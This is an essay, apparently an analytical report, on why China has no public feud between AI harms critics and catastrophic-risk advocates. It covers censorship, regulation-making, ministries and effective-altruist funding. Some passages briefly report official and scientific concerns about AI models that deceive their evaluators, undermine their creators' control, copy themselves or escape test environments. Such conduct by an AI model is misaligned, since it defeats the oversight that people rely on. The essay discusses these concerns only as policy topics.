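The examples show that some critics face consequences, but not how many more people would object if it were safe to do so. The New York Times gives several reasons why the optimism might be genuine. Chinese chatbots are mostly free, medical ones spare people long hospital queues, and many Chinese have seen their lives improve alongside technology within a generation. Some parents said they were comfortable with AI toys because they trusted the government to keep harmful ones off the market. People can sincerely like these products and still have heard little about their dangers, so the optimism may reflect both limits on criticism and real approval.

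Wang asks why ordinary people don't resist AI, and writes to warn American negotiators against treating Beijing's priorities as those of all Chinese people. She doesn't discuss whether people worried about present harms quarrel with people worried about catastrophe. Her argument explains the lack of a public feud between them only if the controls silence one of the groups.

### Lao Dongyan

Wang's main example is Lao Dongyan, a professor of criminal law at Tsinghua University and one of the few prominent people in China who have openly criticised surveillance. In 2019 Lao objected to facial recognition in Beijing's subway.

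On 29 January 2022, Lao wrote on Weibo that the authorities were using the pandemic as a pretext to control people through technology. "Everything is done in the name of security or social stability," she wrote, according to a summary by CCAS, an Indian think tank on China. Her examples included a heavily pregnant woman waiting outside a hospital in the snow. The post disappeared within 20 minutes. According to FORUM-ASIA (2022), a regional human rights network, censors deleted another of her posts on pandemic surveillance that May, and two days later she asked the highest judicial authorities to address the privacy risks of big data and called for laws to limit its use.

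In September 2022, a month before a Party congress, her followers, who numbered more than 400,000, found her account empty. Stella Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that it was unclear how or why this had happened.

Lao was posting again by the summer of 2024, when the government proposed a national internet ID. A state system would replace the identity checks that private companies run, and within days of the draft's release, more than 80 apps had begun trials of it. According to Biometric Update's *China censors online criticism of digital ID plan*, the ID was officially optional, but critics feared it would become compulsory. Lao published a long criticism on Weibo, in which she suggested that the real aim was tighter control over what individuals say online, according to the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 (2025). Her account was then suspended, strangers harassed her,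 and Weibo blocked searches for terms such as "national Internet ID". Wang adds that state media attacked her.

Lao's suspension was temporary, and in November 2025 she was on Weibo defending another legal scholar, Zhao Hong, in an angry public argument about sealing records of drug use. She had also kept her job at Tsinghua, though other professors may well have noticed the consequences of her outspokenness.

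Lao's case supports Wang's claim that open criticism of state surveillance brings punishment. It also shows the limits of what a single critic can do, since no association took up her cause and no newspaper campaigned for her. But her quarrel was with the authorities, and nothing in these accounts suggests she saw AI risk advocates as opponents.

### What critics can say

Wang accepts that the state doesn't suppress all criticism of AI. People can discuss job losses and scams, especially if they present them as matters of responsible governance. The court ruling on the dismissed employee was widely discussed as an example of balancing innovation with worker protection. State media have also pushed back, comparing worries about taxi drivers' jobs to those of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines.

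The New York Times found criticism of several other harms. The head of a leading video game company warned that AI-generated video would create unprecedented problems for intellectual property law. A Chinese feminist group drew attention to tutorials for making sexual deepfakes and reported that its complaints to the platforms had failed. Its example suggests that some groups can still criticise present harms when their targets are platforms and anonymous users.

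Speaking out about protecting children and other vulnerable users is even safer, because the state has taken up the cause. Officials have ordered companies to keep users from becoming dependent on AI companions. Parents' lawsuits and testimony pushed the same issue forward in the United States, but Chinese regulators could act without waiting for parents to organise.

Individuals can generally criticise a product or company without having their posts deleted. The risk is greater when they criticise state surveillance or when their criticism brings people together. Bequelin writes that the authorities consistently refuse to tolerate independent organising. There are exceptions to this pattern, such as the deleted posts about car crashes, which concerned commercial products. Car makers and AI companies matter to the state's economic plans, so criticism of a large firm may also become political.

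### Whether one missing side is enough

These limits affect AI harms critics more than AI risk advocates. A harms critic who studies facial recognition soon has to write about the police, and one who studies delivery algorithms has to write about large employers and the absence of independent unions. Lao, for example, lost her account for discussing an ID scheme. A risk advocate can warn that a future system may escape human control without accusing any official or company, and Xi Jinping has said that China must not let AI "spiral out of control". Yao can therefore speak of existential risk at a state-backed conference.

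These limits could prevent a feud even if the state has no interest in the dispute between the two groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's count of papers suggests that in the West the attacks have come mostly from harms critics. If Chinese controls keep the people most likely to attack out of the public debate, risk advocates have nobody to answer.

These controls haven't silenced every critic of AI harms. Chinese scholars write openly about privacy, liability and biased algorithms, and several have criticised AI's effect on jobs. Any of them could argue, without mentioning the police, the Party or a Chinese company, that talk of extinction distracts from these problems. The authorities might even welcome the argument, since the Global Times has already printed the accusation that American warnings about runaway AI serve the interests of capital. Censorship explains why China has no well-known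 organisation campaigning against surveillance, but it doesn't easily explain why scholars who are free to criticise AI don't criticise the risk advocates.

### The feud over genetically modified food

China has had a fierce public feud over a risky technology before. In 2012 Greenpeace drew attention to a study in which researchers fed about two dozen schoolchildren in Hunan province golden rice, which is genetically modified to supply vitamin A. The researchers had not told the parents that the rice was genetically modified. The authorities dismissed three officials, and the American journal that published the study retracted it in 2015.

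The best-known quarrel began a year after the Greenpeace disclosure. In September 2013 Fang Zhouzi, a biochemist famous for exposing academic fraud, encouraged the public to eat GM maize. Cui Yongyuan, a popular presenter on state television, objected on Weibo that people had a right to know what they were eating and to refuse it. The two men were soon accusing each other of dishonesty, and Cui travelled to the United States to make a documentary about GM food, which he released online in 2014. They sued each other, and in June 2015 a Beijing court found that each had defamed the other and ordered both to pay compensation. Opponents of GM crops also accused Chinese scientists of serving Monsanto, an American seed company, much as Western harms critics accuse risk advocates of serving AI companies.

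The episode does not fit well with the view that limits on organisations explain why China lacks an AI feud. The 1998 rules on supervising units and duplicate groups were already in force. Greenpeace started the golden rice affair, but Cui and Fang needed no association to fight each other, because they had fame, Weibo accounts and enough money for lawyers.

The tighter restrictions that came later may explain part of the difference. Since 2017 a foreign campaign group has had to deal with the police and avoid anything that counts as political, so a disclosure like Greenpeace's would now be riskier. Chinese scientists who gave a foreign group information would also face more risk.

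For individuals, the timing fits less well. The authorities began a campaign against influential Weibo commentators in August 2013. In September, when Cui and Fang started their quarrel, China's highest court and prosecutors declared that a defamatory post could lead to criminal charges once 500 people had shared it or 5,000 had seen it. The feud still continued for two years. Fang lost his Weibo account in October 2014, but this followed his criticism of a nationalist blogger whom Xi had praised and had nothing to do with GM food. The row over drug records in November 2025 shows that scholars and the public can still argue furiously online after another decade of tightening controls.

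The state's attitude may matter more. In 2013 Chinese officials were divided about GM crops. Xi called for bold research but caution in bringing the crops to market, and a retired general attacked GM staples in the Global Times. Cui could therefore oppose the technology without opposing a settled national policy. The government has been much less hesitant about AI. In August 2025 it announced a plan for AI to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

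## A public agenda set by the state

The government plans to spread AI and has committed to keeping it under control. Chinese leaders describe this as giving equal weight to "development and security". In a July 2026 speech, Xi repeated this formula and compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily (published in English as Xi (2026), *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*).

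The state's influence over the public agenda may also help explain why China lacks this rivalry. In the West, AI harms critics and AI risk advocates compete over which dangers politicians should deal with. In China, the state makes much of that choice, and it has chosen to address both kinds of danger. Critics of biased algorithms therefore have less to gain from attacking people who worry about losing control of AI.

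### How a concern becomes a rule

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes four layers of AI policymaking. A change in the real world, such as the release of ChatGPT, raises a problem. The priorities of Xi and the Party shape how officials understand it. Think-tank researchers, AI scientists, journalists and company lobbyists debate it in what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas". Ministries then turn some of their proposals into rules. Proposals often go back and forth between these layers before the rules are final.

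Xi usually gives only general direction on AI. In 2018 he said that AI must be safe (or secure), reliable and controllable, and left the details to others. As of 2023, Sheehan saw no sign that Xi had intervened in specific AI regulations the way he had in the crackdown on private tutoring. People who debate AI policy rarely propose anything that contradicts Xi's known wishes. Sheehan found their debates unusually lively within that limit, partly because the problems were new and technical and the ministries did not yet have established interests to defend.

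*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) follows China's regulation of recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see online, from start to finish. The regulation began with a dispute over the news app Toutiao. In December 2016 the app's founder told a business magazine that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief. The People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, replied that month that algorithms made editors even more necessary. In September 2017 its website attacked recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days. Sheehan reads such articles as signals to lower-level regulators and companies.

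In 2019 the CAC had an industry alliance set up a technical committee on the subject. The committee held workshops with academics, think tanks and companies, and drafted a voluntary pledge and some technical requirements. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee put recommendation algorithms and deepfakes on a long list of legal problems to tackle by 2025, which allowed a bureau of the CAC to start writing rules.

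Officials may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation and ask some of them to write parts of it. The bureau sends its draft to the rest of the CAC, then to other ministries, then to the public for comment, and then back to the ministries. Several agencies usually sign the final version. Technical standards often follow, specifying what companies should test, label or record.

### From sociologists to Article 20

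One provision of the regulation came from academic research. Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Zheng Guanghai of Central China Normal University had spent years surveying delivery riders and studying how algorithms governed their work. In 2020 the magazine Renwu drew heavily on such research for an investigation of the delivery platforms, and that investigation caused the public outcry.

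In July 2021 seven agencies, led by the market regulator and the CAC, told the platforms to stop using "the strictest algorithm" to set delivery times. The following month the CAC published its draft regulation on recommendation algorithms. Most of it covered online content, but it also required companies that assign work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest. That requirement became Article 20 of the final version, which four agencies signed that December.

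Advisers who took part in the drafting told Sheehan that the Renwu article and the outcry led to these provisions. They may have overstated the public's influence, but their account is plausible because a clause on workers' rest is so out of place in a regulation about online content. The timing also helped, as Xi was campaigning for "common prosperity" and regulators were already punishing large technology companies. Article 20 is vague, and Sheehan reports anecdotal evidence that riders' work remained gruelling.

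By Western standards, the sociologists are AI harms critics. They got their concern into a national regulation without having to persuade anyone that another danger deserved less attention.

### What officials said in 2025 and 2026

Senior leaders have spoken about AI risk in person. In January 2025, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, China's top seven officials, warned against unrestrained AI competition at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Xi attended the conference for the first time a year later.

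In his speech there, Xi asked how people should live with thinking machines, how they can ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up with ethical challenges, and how everyone can benefit from AI when the divide keeps widening. He also said that AI must always remain under human control, and he asked other countries not to stretch the idea of national security, as ECNS's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports.

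Xi's words appeared in a technical document within two months. On 14 September, the standards committee TC260 released a new edition of its guidance on AI risks, prepared under the CAC's direction, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) opens with lines that match the Chinese text of his speech almost word for word. The framework is meant to answer his four questions, and it repeats his call for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response. It also adds the concern that AI systems able to improve themselves could develop faster than people can foresee or control.

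The drafters also call for giving development and security equal weight, but in the same sentence they make innovation the "first priority". Sheehan and Singer (2025) had already concluded in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that China gave more weight to the opportunities of development than to the risks, in both rhetoric and practice.

The CAC has been more specific about the risk of losing control of AI. In May 2026 it issued a policy with the state's economic planner and the industry ministry on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The policy names "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. Two weeks later the Foreign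 Ministry repeated that Beijing puts equal emphasis on development and security, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues that Beijing has a long-term strategy of making AI serve social development and stability, which would explain why it has tightened rules and accepted slower releases of new models.

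### Both kinds of danger on one list

Xi's four questions cover thinking machines, ethics and inequality together, and ministries do the same in more detail. TC260's framework, for example, covers biased algorithms and models that deceive their evaluators in the same chapter. The framework isn't law, but regulators can use it to assess companies, according to Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, cited in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

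Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 expanded the sections on both jobs and loss of control when it revised the framework in 2025. Officials who write a list can add one danger without removing another, which weakens the argument that attention to one danger distracts from others.

The official formula also sets security against development. A scholar who wants fairer algorithms and a scientist who fears losing control of AI can both ask for more security, and the person most likely to object to either request is someone who wants faster growth. Chinese reactions to the American calls for a slowdown followed this pattern.

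But officials commit to very little when they add a danger to a list. Binding rules show their priorities more clearly, and Sheehan and Singer find that the main force behind these rules has been control of politically sensitive content. Privacy, discrimination and work have played a smaller part. A Chinese harms critic who felt neglected would therefore have reason to complain about censorship or growth targets. Complaining about Andrew Yao's warnings of existential risk would be safer but wouldn't help much, because those warnings did not push the critic's concern down the agenda.

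### Little to win in public

When California debated the AI safety bill SB 1047, supporters and opponents could try to persuade legislators and voters. China has no competitive national elections, and the CAC has written the main AI regulations itself. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would prepare a national AI law, and scholars have since written drafts, but a public campaign would have no contested vote to influence.

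Chinese experts gain influence mainly when officials ask for their advice. Sheehan found that which experts are consulted depends partly on which bureau leads the drafting and whom the bureau's head knows. Accusing another expert of serving corporate interests in a newspaper article would not obviously make the writer more likely to be consulted.

Companies also lobby without a public opponent. In May 2020 the research arm of Tencent, the owner of WeChat, argued in a report that "deepfake" was an unfair name for all AI-generated media and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. That term had never appeared in Chinese state media, yet the CAC used it in the draft of its next regulation in January 2022. Sheehan could not establish how the term got into the draft. Its adoption may also have hurt Tencent, because the CAC took up the report's broad definition and so regulated far more than face-swapping.

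Public argument can still change a rule. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft regulation on generative AI that required training data and output to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) describes the pushback as unprecedented. Scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, while Baidu, which had just released a chatbot, lobbied quietly. The final version in July was much softer. The dispute was over how much control would hold back growth, and the paper does not describe any fight between scholars concerned with discrimination and scholars concerned with catastrophe.

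The lack of political prizes can't fully explain why China has no such rivalry. Gebru's dispute with Google and the argument over the pause letter did not depend on a bill or an election. The two sides were also competing for attention and moral standing, which commentators can win on Weibo too. Cui Yongyuan and Fang Zhouzi began their feud over GM food in 2013, even though China had no competitive elections.

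### Safety for the Party

Official lists may also make people seem to agree more than they do. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, argued in 2025 that Western analysts, including Sheehan, were too ready to believe that China shared their idea of AI safety. Colville accepts that talks on catastrophic risk are worthwhile, but says the official idea of safety puts the Party's political security first.

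His main evidence is a set of standards the CAC released in March 2025. They require developers to guard against 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values", including "undermining national unity and social stability", come first. Developers must also keep at least 2,000 test questions and update them every month. In one set of sample questions, promoting human rights is treated as a possible threat to state power.

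Colville then tried similar questions on three Chinese chatbots. When he asked about exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, two offered only statements about the government's good work, while Alibaba's recommended some programmes alongside government-sponsored ones. The test was small, and the sample questions were a commercial supplement, though one of the bodies that drafted the standard helped write them. The order of the 31 risks is stronger evidence, because it is in the standard itself.

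The 2026 framework also includes dangers to the state. OhmyNews' Korean commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* points out that the framework covers ideological security and foreign export controls as well as models that escape human control, and concludes that Beijing fears technology that escapes the order of state and society.

A scholar who considers censorship a harm of AI can't add it to an official agenda that treats censorship as protection. The agenda would also exclude a concern of at least one Western risk advocate. Colville notes that Benjamin Hilton counts authoritarian governments' use of AI to control information among the catastrophic risks. The absence of public complaints about the agenda is therefore weak evidence of how many experts accept it.

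### Rival ministries

China's ministries compete over AI policy, but this has not created rival camps. Sheehan cites a description of them as a "fractious and highly competitive group", always trying to get their own policies adopted at higher levels. In April 2018, for example, the CAC and the broadcasting regulator each summoned Toutiao's representatives. The CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator went further, permanently banning the parent company's joke-sharing app.

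The agency leading AI policy has also changed with the leadership's priorities. Singer and Sheehan describe how the Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated the 2017 national AI plan, when growth came first. The CAC took over from 2020, as the Party tightened its control of technology companies. The state's economic planner gained a larger role after ChatGPT appeared and the economy weakened.

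The science ministry is the closest China has to an ethics ministry. It wrote the first draft of national guidance on the ethics of science and technology, and a committee attached to it issued ethical norms for AI in 2021. But those norms also require that humans keep control over AI, and the committee's chairman, Xue Lan, has since co-signed warnings that AI could cause human extinction. The CAC mostly handles security and online content, but it also wrote the protections for delivery riders.

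Each agency has therefore claimed both kinds of danger, probably because an additional danger can justify more authority, while dismissing one as imaginary would leave it to rival agencies. The agencies also share experts. The CAC often uses scholars from think tanks attached to the science and industry ministries, and it asks other agencies to sign its final rules so that they will help enforce them. The algorithm rules probably ban using algorithms for unfair competition because the market regulator signed them. Each agency can add its own clause in this bargaining without attacking anyone else's.

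In *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, published in September 2025, Geopolitechs reported that academics were still debating AI governance intensely, but that the government had grown more cautious and much of the debate seemed to have little influence on policy. This is less encouraging than Sheehan's account of the world of ideas, which covers 2017 to 2023, when the CAC was issuing one new regulation after another.

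Having little influence over policy could make experts either more or less likely to feud. Experts who can't change a decision have less reason to discredit each other, but they also have less to lose by quarrelling, and academics everywhere quarrel over matters that officials ignore. It is therefore hard to explain by the policy process alone why an intense debate has not become a feud.

### Ranking the dangers

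Listing every risk avoids a dispute only until officials must decide which risks need a mandatory standard and which can wait. They have begun drafting a mandatory standard for the safety of AI agents, and TC260's new framework contains principles for grading risks by severity.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence could escape human control, but ranked the danger as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely in the near future. Western harms critics reason similarly, but the think tank was assessing many risks at once and didn't need to accuse anyone of spreading a distraction.

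Such choices could become harder to keep quiet. If AI destroyed many jobs while officials spent heavily on testing the most advanced models, labor economists would have a reason to object to these priorities, and they could do so in the state's own terms by appealing to social stability. But the experts with the most influence over the priorities are often those whom officials invite to help draft the rules, and most of that work happens in private.

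## Missing money from effective altruism

Effective-altruist donors paid for much of the Western work on catastrophic risk but appear to have spent very little in mainland China. Experts need a salary long before officials ask for their advice, so one explanation for the missing rivalry is that, without this money, no separate group of AI risk advocates grew up in China for AI harms critics to attack.

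### How donors built a separate group

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, begins with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded under another name in 2000. A few private donors kept it going. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute. The larger change came in 2016, when Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, started a programme on AI risk. By 2023 the foundation had made $330 million in grants and was the field's main funder. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

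The money paid for courses, conferences, fellowships and research posts, which universities provide for established disciplines. The field had no degrees of its own, so funders often backed people without the usual credentials, and much of the research appeared on online forums without peer review. A student could take an online course, win a fellowship and join a safety organisation without studying in a department where harms critics taught. This route may have kept the two groups apart as much as any difference of opinion did.

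The training programme ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) began as a student project. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes the foundation's 2019 grant of $250,000 to students connected with Stanford who wanted to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year. It reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security, some at the largest AI companies and in government institutions.

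The sums have since grown. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the foundation's funding for AI safety, security and training at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and forecasts more than $1 billion for 2026. The foundation committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. The foundation has also hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

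### The money as an accusation

Harms critics treated this wealth as a reason for distrust. In November 2022 Timnit Gebru published an essay in Wired against what she called effective altruism's dangerous brand of AI safety. She objected to the influence of the movement's billionaire backers over what researchers work on. The backers she listed included Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had collapsed that month. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who advised congressional offices and federal agencies on AI. Critics feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention away from present harms.

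The donors' ties to AI companies made the accusation easier to make. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, and Campos and Schiff describe a long quarrel among risk advocates over the grant. Some said it had helped OpenAI speed up AI development. Others answered that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant bought some influence over its attitude to safety. A harms critic could take the grant as a sign that the people warning of catastrophe and the people building the technology belonged to the same circle.

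The accusation is partly true. Campos and Schiff write that steady funding let Open Philanthropy express its own strategic preferences and ideology through many channels. But a donor's preferences don't determine whether the danger is real, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had established careers before they joined the warnings about AI.

Western harms critics have donors too, but those donors give much less than AI safety's do. Gebru launched DAIR in December 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest. In October 2025 a similar group called Humanity AI announced $500 million over five years, for subjects that include education and the arts as well as the harms of AI. Spread evenly, that is $100 million a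 year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

### A cautious start in China

Effective altruists took an interest in China early but mostly decided to go slowly. In 2018 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argued against rushing to translate the movement's material into other languages, because a bad first impression would be hard to undo. Most attempts to translate it into Chinese came years later.

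80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* recommends this work only with strong warnings that one person acting alone could damage the whole field and that a safety job at a Chinese AI company might simply speed up the technology. The guide counts the government ties of Chinese think tanks and university departments as an advantage because their advice reaches officials more directly. People who followed the guide in China would usually join existing institutions instead of founding new ones.

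A student ran into trouble trying to found something new at NYU Shanghai, a joint Chinese and American university. In September 2022 the student started an eight-week fellowship on effective altruism called Arete, a Greek word for excellence. The advertising avoided the movement's vocabulary, and the student took advice on names, meeting places and even emails. In the final semester, nine of twelve participants attended every meeting. About four afterwards pledged part of their income to charity, at least for a trial period. One was working on bias in recommendation algorithms, and one was seriously considering a career in AI safety.

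The group's position at the university was never secure. The officials who oversee student clubs worried about foreign influence because the organiser had close links with the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford. The administration also pressed the group to merge with an existing club, much as national rules discourage a second association with the same purpose. The organiser paused the fellowship indefinitely after two semesters. Some participants wanted to continue, but the organiser advised them to reconsider because people had to be careful what they said, even on campus.

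Others blamed the movement's name. *AI Safety in China: Part 2*, a 2023 LessWrong post by someone who hoped to build the field in China, called effective altruism "a toxic brand" there and attributed the problem to the idea of altruism itself. One commenter thought many Chinese families remembered people who had claimed moral superiority and then deceived them. Another cited Bankman-Fried. The post also objected to employers in the movement who wanted safety researchers to promise never to work on making AI more capable, a condition Chinese researchers found repugnant. In the West, such promises help distinguish one group from another.

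The same post gave its author's guess that 10 to 20 people had jobs in AI safety in China, mostly expatriates and mostly effective altruists. Readers disputed much of the post. One blamed the language barrier for the lack of activity, and another pointed out that prominent Chinese scientists had just signed the statement on extinction. The figure is certainly out of date. The 2026 version of the 80,000 Hours guide lists safety research at Peking University, Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Fudan and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

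Foreign donors also had legal worries. The law on overseas NGOs requires a Chinese partner and a filing with the police, which makes it very hard to give quickly or take small bets, and much of what made their giving effective elsewhere depended on doing so. The first MATS grant was a small bet on a student project. In 2026, Coefficient Giving took only 12 days from its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million for him to set up an institute.

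### Grants about China and meetings with Chinese scientists

Since then, these donors have paid for research about China and for meetings with Chinese scientists. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, published in May 2026, credits Coefficient Giving with creating the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that translates Chinese AI documents. The foundation was then hiring grantmakers with a China background and expected to fund more work on the United States and China. In June 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published a report, supported by the foundation, on Chinese AI as a threat to American security. A Chinese institute considering a grant application would have noticed the foundation's support for that report.

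The closest thing to funding for Chinese risk advocates is support for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. These meetings bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao, Bengio and the British computer scientist Stuart Russell. The first took place at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, and later ones in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The participants publish a joint statement after each meeting. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Shanghai in 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, they agreed that some systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them.

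The Safe AI Forum, a Western non-profit, runs the dialogues. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum* lists two Open Philanthropy grants to the non-profit, worth $1,167,513 together. That is roughly a thousandth of what the foundation expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. The grants pay for meetings between Chinese scientists and foreign colleagues, but not for permanent posts in China or a Chinese organisation with its own spokesperson.

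None of these grant recipients is in mainland China. Coefficient Giving doesn't publish every grant, so it may have funded work there without disclosing it. But undisclosed grants couldn't have contributed to a public rivalry the way open funding did in the West, where critics knew who paid the risk advocates and could say so.

### Who pays for AI safety work in China

Much of the Chinese work depends on the state. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which have done the most to promote research on catastrophic risk, are both state-backed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that China's main AI standards body has set up a working group on AI safety, and that a state-backed testing institution now also tests for risks from the most advanced models. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai laboratory leads the working group, according to Matt Sheehan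 in the ChinaTalk discussion. The same people often warn of catastrophe and write official standards.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly traces CnAISDA to a small group of Chinese scientists who became concerned about AI safety in the late 2010s, before any large foreign programme existed in China. The association's prominent figures include Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. They had high standing before they took up the subject and did not need a foundation to give them a platform.

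Companies pay for safety staff too, but largely to satisfy regulators. Sheehan says that Chinese companies test for extreme risks far less than American ones, partly because government requirements already take up their effort. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, likewise found that Chinese laboratories treat safety more as compliance than as a research priority. One sign of change is a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of Toutiao, which Concordia AI listed among its topics in October 2026. Still, a compliance team has to deal with whatever regulators list, including political content, privacy and loss of control, so it has little reason to take sides over which danger matters most.

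### Concordia AI

The Chinese organisation most like a Western safety group is Concordia AI. Its founder, Brian Tse, is a former J.P. Morgan investment banker, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a profile for a Singapore conference on AI. He is an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group that began at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford. By early 2022 Concordia had organised a lecture series on alignment, for which it translated writing from the Western risk camp into Chinese. Speakers from the same camp included Paul Christiano, a former head of safety research at OpenAI, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute.

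Concordia has since built ties with Chinese institutions. GovAI's *Brian Tse* lists Tse as a member of the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance and as an AI expert for the think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology, the official body for scientists. Concordia has offices in Beijing and Singapore, and it wrote a framework for managing AI risks with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Tse discussed the framework in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Chinese AI*.

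In its 2024 report on AI safety in China, Concordia AI described itself as a certified social enterprise and the only one in the country working on AI safety and governance. It said that no government or political group funded it, and disclosed consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. The disclosure does not mention foundations or private donors, so it is unclear whether Concordia has received money from the effective altruism movement. Part of its income did come from the kind of company that a campaigning organisation would criticise.

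Concordia also keeps in touch with grantees of the Western donors. Kwan Yee Ng, who works there, presented its research at an event held by the American safety non-profit FAR.AI (Ng, 2024, *AI Policy in China*, has the full talk). A year later Open Philanthropy recommended $28,675,000 over three years for FAR.AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*. Nothing suggests that any of that money was for Concordia, but a critic could still cite the talk as a connection to the donors.

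Nobody in China seems to have made a public issue of it. Concordia gives critics little to attack, since it deals with present harms as well as catastrophic risk. The speakers at its Shanghai forum, which it reported on in August 2026, included both Bengio and Alondra Nelson, an American sociologist who led the White House's work on the "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which covers discrimination, privacy and unsafe automated systems. Concordia's newsletter has also covered AI's effects on employment. Concordia advises official bodies and sells its services to companies, so it would lose more than it would gain from a public quarrel.

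### When both kinds of money are scarce

The missing money explains one difference well. In the West, donors funded separate training, jobs and institutions for risk advocates. In China, people with the same fears mostly stayed in universities and state laboratories, beside colleagues who worked on privacy or discrimination. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, says existential risk comes up far less in Chinese discussion than in Berkeley, California, where many safety organisations have offices. He also thinks donors and researchers who care about existential risk pay less attention to dangers such as job loss. If he is right, the money affects how sharply people separate these dangers, as well as how many people study existential risk.

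The lack of effective altruist money does not explain why some Chinese scientists fear catastrophe, or why others reject that fear. Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun, two advisers on national AI strategy, summarised possible safeguards from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in their 2021 paper, and they had read other classic works of the Western risk camp. These ideas reached China through books and papers that cost almost nothing. Senior scientists in China were therefore making the arguments that Western harms critics attack, without funding from a foundation.

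Timing in the West also weakens the financial explanation. The worst of the quarrel came by 2023, when Open Philanthropy's total had reached $330 million. Since then annual sums have risen about sixfold, while harms critics have softened their tone. The feud may have needed a visible donor to begin, but it didn't grow more bitter as funding rose.

The lack of independent funding for harms critics may matter more. If harms critics made the fiercest attacks in the West, then China would have had few people to start a feud even if its risk advocates had been well funded. The law on overseas NGOs applies to both Coefficient Giving and the Ford Foundation, which opened an office in Beijing in 1988. Chinese scholars who study delivery riders or biased algorithms generally work for universities and academies, and no Chinese counterpart of DAIR pays them a salary that doesn't depend on those employers.

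If foundations had instead paid Chinese harms critics and nobody had paid risk advocates, the critics could still have attacked Yao or Gao, but those scientists have no large private fund behind them. With an independent income, the critics would more probably have criticized police surveillance or the delivery platforms, and the restrictions on criticism would then have applied to them. Scarcity of both kinds of money therefore explains more than the absence of effective altruism alone, because it leaves critics without a richly funded target or an independent income.

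The scarcity of effective altruist money is only partly a separate explanation, because the rules on foreign funding helped cause it. Those rules don't fully explain it, since Chinese billionaires could fund institutes focused on AI risk or AI harms without falling under the law on overseas groups. Established donors, many of whom made their money in property, have tended to support local causes. Younger donors from the technology industry have wider interests, but none has become known for funding a Chinese AI safety movement or its critics. Donors would also have to consider how officials might see an institute that criticised AI policy.

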